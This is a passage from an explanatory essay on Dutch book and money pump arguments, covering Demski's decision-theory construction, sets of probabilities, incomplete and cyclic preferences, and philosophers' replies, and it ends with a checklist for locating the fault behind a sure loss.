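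She can miss a guaranteed gain by refusing trades. Suppose she holds [A, $1], and the bookmaker offers to buy it for 50 cents and then sell it back for 45. The two trades together would earn her 5 cents. If she considers them one at a time, she refuses the first because she wants at least 60 cents. This isn't a generalized Dutch book, because she does exactly as well as she would have by keeping her starting prospect. Demski counts that as regret, but not strict regret. She can avoid the mistake by considering both trades together.

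### Sets of probabilities

The set of probabilities for A from 0.3 to 0.6 represents her prices. She buys a contract if its expected payoff is at least the asking price under every probability in the set, and she sells if the offer is at least the expected payoff under every one. At 45 cents she does neither, because the expected payoff is higher than the price under some of the probabilities and lower under others.

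*When No Price Is Right* compares an agent whose preferences have gaps to someone who adopts only the opinions that a group of experts share. Each expert has a complete ranking, and she makes a trade only if all of them would. The paper assumes that her willingness to trade depends only on the net change in what she has, and that she will combine acceptable trades or scale them up. Any ranking that meets the paper's conditions is the consensus of some collection of complete rankings.

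Walley distinguished avoiding a sure loss from the stricter requirement of coherence. Suppose an agent will pay up to 30 cents for a $1 contract on a win, 20 cents for one on a draw, and 40 cents for one on "win or draw". No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from these prices, because if the chances of a win and a draw are 30% and 20%, none of her purchases loses money on average.

But she will pay 50 cents for the first two contracts together, and they pay exactly the same as the third, so her buying price of 40 cents for "win or draw" is too low. To be coherent, she must raise it to at least 50 cents. It could be 60 cents, for example, if she is confident that the home team has at least a 60% chance of avoiding defeat but is unsure how to divide this between a win and a draw.

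An agent avoids a sure loss if at least one probability function gives every contract an expected payoff no lower than her buying price. She is coherent if, in addition, each buying price equals the lowest expected payoff that any of these functions gives. A Dutch book argument establishes only that she should avoid a sure loss. To defend coherence, we also have to say that it is a mistake to refuse a contract at 45 cents while being willing to buy the same payments in two parts for a total of 50 cents.

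### From prizes to acceptable gambles

The prices so far concern money, but an agent's preferences between prizes can also have gaps. Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda showed how to treat both kinds of gap together in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (2017). They started from acts like Anscombe and Aumann's, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state. They also assumed independence, which means that mixing each of two acts with a third in the same proportions doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

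It follows that only the difference between two acts matters. Suppose the prizes are a hamper and nothing, and nothing is the worst prize in every state. One act gives her a hamper if it rains. Another gives her a 30% chance of a hamper whatever the weather. Exchanging the second act for the first has this effect:

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a hamper | +70 points | −30 points |
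| Change in the chance of nothing | −70 points | +30 points |

The second row adds no information, because the chances in each state must add up to 100%. We can therefore drop the worst prize and treat it as zero. This leaves a gamble that gains 70 or loses 30, like buying a $100 contract on rain for $30. If she prefers the first act, this gamble is acceptable to her.

If she can also win a book, each gamble has two numbers for every state, one for the chance of a hamper and one for the chance of a book. Shifting some chance from the worst prize to either of these is always a gain. A gamble that swaps some chance of a hamper for the same chance of a book may be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the same goes for the reverse swap. The collection of acceptable gambles therefore reflects gaps in her tastes as well as in her beliefs.

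The method needs a fixed worst prize so that the agent counts any increase in the chances of the other prizes as a gain. It also relies on independence, which lets us add acceptable gambles and multiply them by any positive number. Armendt's traveller doesn't combine dollar bets this way, since he would bet his spare dollar on a five or bet it on a six, but wouldn't make both bets. In *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (2023), Miranda and Zaffalon dropped the linear scale and stated payoffs in money. They used a more general rule, called a closure operator, to determine which other gambles an agent must accept given those she accepts already. She can then refuse to double a bet without being irrational, but a bookmaker can no longer assume that she will accept his offers together just because she would accept each one alone.

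### Extending incomplete preferences

Each probability from 0.3 to 0.6 describes a complete agent with a single price for [A, $1]. These agents fill the original agent's gap in different ways without reversing any of her preferences. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce used this idea as a test of rationality. Incomplete preferences pass if at least one complete and coherent ordering extends them.

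This condition is weaker than requiring the agent to hold such an ordering herself. She meets it because her preferences can be extended to one, either by ranking the egg above the album or by ranking the album above the egg, and she doesn't have to adopt either ranking.

To apply the test to Demski's argument, we first fill the gaps in the agent's original preferences and then add money and contracts. Filling a gap ranks propositions that the agent hadn't ranked, so it is not a conservative extension. A book against one completed ordering might therefore exploit a preference the agent never had, so the bookmaker needs a book against every way of completing the agent's preferences.

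He has one for the agent with the raffle. Her preferences about the apple, the banana, the cake and the dishcloth already conflict, so no further opinions could make them coherent. If she had no view about "apple or cake" and "banana or cake", she would pass the test.

One objection is that the test is too lenient. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has no view about X and Z will pass, even though every coherent extension of her preferences ranks X above Z. A stricter test would require her to hold every preference on which all the coherent extensions agree. This is like the step from avoiding a sure loss to full coherence, and she can still have no view about the egg and the album.

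The test also applies to her preferences, not her choices. The owner of the egg passes, but she might still swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back. Gustafsson discusses a version of this case from Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one completed ordering supports the first swap and another supports the second, but no single ordering supports both. She needs a policy for choosing as well as preferences that pass the test.

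A critic may instead find the test too demanding, and ask why an agent's preferences should depend on opinions she may never form. The raffle example answers this well, because its conflict is between preferences she already has. The answer is weaker if the extension must also include things like Savage's constant acts, since she might then fail the test because of what the theorist added.

Gustafsson would reject the test because it doesn't require completeness. He also thinks completeness is easier to achieve than it sounds. A calculator doesn't store every sum, but it can work out any we ask for. Similarly, an agent needs only a disposition to rank two options when she compares them. This answers the complaint that nobody could think about every pair of options in advance, but it doesn't help the owner of the egg, who has compared the egg with the album and still has no ranking.

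### Quantities that no real price fits

An agent may also lack a price for a contract even when her preferences are complete. Suppose a contract pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. A version that pays nothing if the first heads comes after the tenth toss is worth $10, because each of the ten tosses contributes one dollar to the average. The full contract never pays less than this version, so it must be worth at least $10. The same reasoning shows it is worth at least n dollars for every n.

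An agent who would rather have a contract than any sum of money has no gap in her preferences between the two, but no real number is large enough to be the contract's price. An infinite price wouldn't be enough either, because she could prefer two copies of the contract to one, or the contract with a dollar to the contract alone.

*When No Price Is Right* represents such preferences with nonstandard numbers, which, like Demski's money, include infinite and infinitesimal quantities. Demski's agent has to compare prospects that contain infinitesimal sums, whereas the agent in *When No Price Is Right* makes trades that involve only ordinary numbers, and we use the nonstandard ones afterwards to describe her preferences. The paper also shows how to extend these preferences to a larger set of quantities.

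Real-number prices can also fail because two options are too close in value. The agent who cares about the exact length of her walk may prefer a $1 contract on one length to nothing, but refuse to pay any positive real amount for it.

Whether the agent must prefer the contract to nothing depends on the definition of dominance. Demski's Dutch book against zero prices in effect uses weak dominance, under which one option is better than another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. De Finetti used uniform dominance, which requires the better option to pay at least some fixed positive amount more in every case. The contract pays nothing unless the walk has one particular length, so under uniform dominance she may price it at zero.

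## Judging what a sure loss says about the original preferences

Nobody loses real money in Demski's game. The agent starts with preferences about things like walks, films and the weather, and the game adds money, contracts and a bookmaker. She may never meet such a bookmaker. A critic can therefore accept that every Dutch book in the game produces a sure loss and still ask what is wrong with her original preferences.

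The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern of argument, in which we judge an attitude by the choices it leads to. In Demski's game the choices are imaginary too, so we need a reason to think they reveal anything about the agent's real attitudes.

### If the loss itself is the fault

Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Dutch books, finds it hard to defend the simplest view, that incoherent prices are irrational because they can lose the agent money. The agent can refuse to bet. She may know no clever bookmakers, or have good reason to think that none will trouble her. Assuming that she takes every bet she considers fair doesn't save the argument, because people don't do that. Even a certain loss may be worth accepting if it is small and the alternative is risking a large one.

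Refusal works differently in Demski's game. Every menu includes what the agent already holds, so she can always keep it. But if she prefers the alternative, keeping what she has means choosing against her own ranking. She can avoid this conflict by staying out of the game, since she never has to play.

Hájek points out that incoherent prices can also guarantee a gain. The agent who priced contracts on rain and on no rain at 40 cents each lost 20 cents by selling both. If someone sells her both at the same prices, she pays 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. Reversing the bets always turns a sure loss into a sure gain, which Hájek calls a "Czech Book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to break them.

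He solves this by considering every bet the agent finds fair or better, instead of only those at exactly her prices. Someone who prices both contracts at 50 cents will buy them for 40 cents each, and she makes the same 20 cents. So coherent people can also make guaranteed gains from bargains, but only incoherent people will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski's agent already accepts bargains, because she takes whatever she prefers.

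This removes the symmetry, but the loss still depends on meeting a bookmaker. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to avoid that dependence in 1976 by starting with forced betting, where the agent must announce her prices and an opponent then decides which side of each bet she takes and how large it is. If the opponent is trying to win, she should announce coherent prices.

Even so, the best price to announce may not match her belief. Suppose she is 70% confident that a sentence is a logical truth and knows that otherwise it is a contradiction. Her opponent has worked out which it is. If she prices a $1 contract on the sentence at 70 cents, she loses 30 cents if it is true and 70 cents if it is false, an average loss of 42 cents. If she prices it at $1, she loses nothing if it is true and a dollar if it is false, an average loss of 30 cents. She does better to announce $1, although her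 evidence supports only 70% confidence. Vineberg traces objections of this kind to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara (1979).

If a sure loss is a fault only because of the harm it does, then losing imaginary money is not a fault. Demski's argument therefore matters only if the Dutch book reveals a flaw that the agent's preferences already had before any bets were offered.

### One option with two values

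Ramsey wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". He called this absurd, and only then mentioned a cunning bettor. Skyrms took him to mean that a Dutch book illustrates an existing inconsistency, and Armendt developed this reading.

Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving the same thing two different values at the same time, both of which guide choice. Someone who prices [⊤, $1] at 90 cents has this fault, because the contract amounts to a gift of a dollar. She has it whether or not anyone trades with her, so Armendt thinks complaints about missing bookmakers "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". A large reward for being inconsistent might make it worthwhile, but she would still be inconsistent. Armendt adds that the flaw is in her judgements and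 needn't make her crazy or blameworthy.

This reading suits imaginary money much better, since a thought experiment can reveal two conflicting values as well as a real trade can. But it doesn't fit all of Demski's Dutch books. An agent who prefers a walk to a film, a film to a concert, and a concert to a walk has compared three different pairs without giving any option two values. Ramsey's words fit her better, because what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Someone who ranks a dry day above both a sunny day and a cloudy one hasn't valued the same thing twice either, unless we already assume that the value of a dry day comes from the kinds of day it could be. Armendt also accepts that his diagnosis covers only half of additivity.

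Vineberg raises a different problem. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may be 90% confident that it is true. If the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, she breaks them, yet she may have no other opinion that conflicts with this one. Armendt could reply that a $1 contract on the theorem is just a dollar under another description. But someone who hasn't heard of the proof has no way of knowing that, and her evidence may support exactly 90% confidence.

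Demski's game avoids this case because of how it treats propositions. If the agent's algebra identifies the theorem with ⊤, she can't price the two differently, and if it allows the theorem to be false, 90 cents is a coherent price. Demski eventually wants to relax his assumptions for agents with limited processing power, who may not know which propositions are certain to be true.

### Removing preference from the argument

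Armendt's inconsistency concerns how an agent values her options. Other philosophers have tried to show that incoherent beliefs are faulty simply as beliefs. Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) begins by comparing someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" with someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q". Both fall short of ideal rationality in much the same way, and neither mistake seems to have anything to do with money.

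Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identified a person's degree of belief with the betting quotient she regards as fair. If someone can make a Dutch book from her quotients, they can't all be fair, just as inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Vineberg replies that the person may not have the concept of a fair bet, or may know that a sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction, believe it to degree one half, and realise that half the stake can't be a fair price. Howson and Urbach explained fairness in terms of advantage to avoid relying on preference or utility, but Maher argued in 1997 that their explanation fails.

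Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, separates belief from betting more thoroughly. He notes that degrees of belief explain much besides choices. For example, someone becomes frightened as she grows more confident that a stranger is in the house, and an athlete may perform badly because he doesn't expect to succeed. Christensen can even imagine a being that has degrees of belief but no preferences. He therefore says only that a belief can justify treating certain odds as fair, and doesn't define beliefs by bets.

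In 1996 he had said that beliefs justify these odds other things being equal. Maher objected that a sure loss might then arise because other things weren't equal, in which case the beliefs needn't be at fault. Christensen responded by restricting the argument to simple agents, who care only about money. It then has four steps:

1. If a simple agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set of bets at matching odds guarantees her a loss.
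2. Her degrees of belief justify treating each of these bets as fair. For example, if she believes P to degree 2/3, she should consider it fair to win $1 if P is true and lose $2 if it is false.
3. If odds offered to her at the same time allow a sure loss, there is something wrong with that set of odds.
4. If her beliefs justify each of the odds in such a set, there is something wrong with her beliefs.

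The fourth step wouldn't work for everyone, because one bet can change how much another is worth to an agent. This doesn't happen with a simple agent, who values the millionth dollar as much as the first. Christensen extends the conclusion to everyone else because he thinks the simple agent's strange values only make the defect easier to see.

Maher also argued that the reasoning needs another premise, that beliefs which justify two bets separately also justify them together. Someone who believes P and not-P to degree 1/3 each might deny this, and we can't answer them by citing additivity, which is what we are trying to prove. Christensen replies that the fourth step relies on a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which people can share without having any view about additivity.

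That intuition seems right, but it doesn't determine how beliefs should fit together. The earlier Choquet agent, who gives rain and no rain weights of 0.4 each, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and has a definite rule for combining bets. If we treat these weights as her degrees of belief, she will reject the second step. She will buy a $1 contract on rain for 40 cents but won't sell one for less than 60 cents, so she doesn't consider both sides of the bet fair at 40 cents.

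Vineberg's main objection is still that the simple agent's desires contribute to the loss. She adds that a simple agent surrounded by people offering Czech books would get more of the only thing she wants by being incoherent. Christensen can accept this second point, since a belief can be profitable without being justified. The main objection is harder to answer, because the argument evaluates the beliefs only through bets, which are good or bad only in relation to what the agent wants.

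Even if Christensen is right, his argument doesn't help Demski much. Christensen takes an agent's existing beliefs and imagines them in someone with simpler desires. Demski starts with preferences alone and defines probabilities as prices, which the agent doesn't have until Demski adds money. In Demski's game, the agent therefore has no earlier beliefs that a Dutch book could discredit.

### Demski's doubts about his construction

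In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski describes his argument as a series of thought experiments. The agent decides what she would choose if money and contracts existed, subject to his conditions. If those choices allow a Dutch book, we show it to her. She is then supposed to change the choices and, if that isn't enough, her original preferences. Demski admits that an inconsistency in the thought experiments isn't directly an inconsistency in the original preferences.

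He also worries that the setup is contrived because of its fractional contracts, its definition of regret, and its list of conditions on money.

He wondered whether other choices would lead to a different decision theory, and some would. Without contract independence, no Dutch book would work against the agent who values each extra dollar half as much as the last. If agents could settle their own ties, an agent could safely set a price of zero on a contract that pays if a coin lands on its edge. But neither change would help the agent who ranks a dry day above both a sunny day and a cloudy one.

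Demski accepts that the agent may find the thought experiments convincing only to the extent that they resemble situations she believes in. Someone who regularly buys insurance may take a contract on rain seriously, but she has less reason to care how she would use infinitesimal money to price a contract on the exact length of a walk.

Demski suggests that we might instead be trying to persuade the agent's designer, who can choose coherent preferences from the start. But he doesn't see why a designer should give special attention to these hypothetical cases. If the designer expects the agent to trade in real markets, avoiding exploitation is a good reason to care about coherence, but we then have to account for real money, including debts and delays.

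He also suggests that money might make coherence "contagious". If the agent cares about one thing roughly independently of everything else, and that thing behaves like money, we could use it to argue that the rest of her preferences should be coherent too.

We can try this on the agent with cyclic preferences about a walk, a film and a concert. Suppose she also cares about how many trees a charity plants in a distant forest. Each tree matters equally to her, however she spends her afternoon, and each of her preferences between outings outweighs the loss of one tree. If she starts with the concert and 1,000 trees, she would rather have:

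- the film and 999 trees than the concert and 1,000;
- the walk and 998 trees than the film and 999;
- the concert and 997 trees than the walk and 998.

She would prefer each step to the one before, but she ends up with the same concert and three fewer trees. She already has all of these preferences, and they are about real things rather than imaginary money we added, so the extension can't be the cause of the loss.

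However, the trees have to matter to her independently of everything else, and Demski's lemma was meant to avoid this kind of condition on her original preferences. If she cares about nothing in this way, the argument doesn't apply to her. To find her probabilities, we would also need to make the number of trees depend on other propositions. A charity could plant extra trees if it rains, but Jeffrey's objection applies again to propositions that she thinks nobody could link to tree planting.

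### Deciding each offer separately

The agent trades around the cycle only if she considers each offer by itself. Demski notes that his agent apparently has to "forget" her earlier choices, so we aren't letting her fully understand the game. If she remembered them, she might notice that she was paying to go in circles, and stop trading.

Demski cites Levy (2014), *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, which discusses this reply. Levy describes the standard objections to money pumps as ways of avoiding exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. On that view, stopping protects the agent's money but leaves her preferences cyclic. Someone who thinks that exploitation is the only evidence against cyclic preferences will say that an agent who stops has no irrationality to remove.

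The agent could also look ahead and refuse the first trade. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) accepts that reasoning backwards from the last choice protects her from the standard money pump. But he had already devised a modified pump in which this reasoning leads her to defeat her own aims.

A short example shows how foresight can cause a loss. Suppose she is due to go for a walk and knows that she will receive these offers:

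| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | Walk minus 1¢ | Second offer |
| Second | Film | Third offer |
| Third | Concert | Walk |

At the third offer, she would take the concert, because she prefers it to the walk. Declining the second offer would therefore get her the concert, so she would accept the film instead. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between the walk minus a cent and the film. She prefers the walk by more than a cent, so she pays. She could have had the walk for free by declining all three offers.

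She loses money even though she remembers everything and foresaw every offer. If she had considered each offer separately, she would have turned down the first two and taken the concert, which she prefers to the walk she started with. In the standard money pump, by contrast, the short-sighted agent loses money.

An agent could avoid paying by planning to decline every offer and keeping to the plan. The owner of the Fabergé egg could do this without acting against any preference, because she had no preference between the egg and the album, but the agent with cyclic preferences would have to turn down a concert that she prefers to the walk. Gustafsson rejects such plans even for the egg's owner. *A Deluxe Money Pump* gives another answer to the objection that an agent with foresight could avoid the pump, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified version.

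How far the agent can look ahead depends on what she knows. In another paper, Rabinowicz describes the bookmaker in these arguments as knowing no more than the agent. If she knows what offers are coming, she can use foresight, and the bookmaker needs a modified pump. Otherwise, he knows more than she does, because he knows his own plans. Armendt's version of the requirement on the bookmaker's knowledge allows this, because it only rules out extra information about the world.

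Gustafsson has also proposed a synchronic money pump, which doesn't depend on a series of choices over time. Adrian Piper argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that cyclic choice can't be separated from time. Levy thinks objections like those to the original pump also apply to a synchronic one.

Memory and foresight matter only for some of Demski's Dutch books. He needs more than one trade to exploit cyclic preferences or choices that change with the menu. The books for averaging, for the price of ⊤, and for the law linking prices to values each need only one trade, followed by tests, so the agent has no earlier trades to remember. But the objection still matters, because Demski relies on transitivity to show that the agent has well-defined values.

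Whether offers can be withdrawn also matters. In Quiggin's regret theory, earlier offers stay open, which blocks the money pump for transitivity. According to Demski, an agent can then use different utility functions for different menus. Money pumps still require her to use the same function whenever the best achievable outcome is the same.

Changing one rule of the game therefore leads to a different theory of preference, as Demski feared. We can't tell from this what would happen to his derivation of probability, because Quiggin takes probability theory for granted. Demski's rule is more realistic where offers expire, as they often do in shops, while Quiggin's is more suitable for an agent whose earlier options stay open. Such an agent has less reason to worry about a loss that depends on losing those options.

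### A checklist for a critic

When a bookmaker produces a book, a critic can check where the fault lies as follows:

- Change the agent's prices without changing her original ranking. If this can make her safe from every book, the fault is in the extension.
- If no prices help, change the rules of the game. Let her settle her own ties, or keep earlier offers open. If the book no longer works, anyone who blames her original preferences must defend the rule it relied on.
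- Look for conditions on money that the book needs, especially contract independence. The book counts against her original preferences only if we have reason to accept those conditions.

Applied to the main examples, these checks give the following results:

| What the bookmaker exploits | Would new prices help? | What the book relies on | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price of 90¢ for [⊤, $1] | Yes | One trade and one test | Extension |
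| A dry day valued at 50¢ when the law gives $1 | Yes | Contract prices that add up | Extension |
| No preference between the egg and the album | No | Treating a gap as a tie | Game |
| A dry day ranked level with a sunny day and above a cloudy one | No | The bookmaker's right to settle ties | Game, unless risking a loss with no chance of gain is a fault |
| A cycle of walk, film and concert | No | Offers that expire | Original preferences, if we accept that rule |
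| The raffle ranking that no probabilities fit | No | Contract independence | Original preferences, if we accept that condition |
| A dry day ranked above both a sunny day and a cloudy one | No | One trade and one test | Original preferences |
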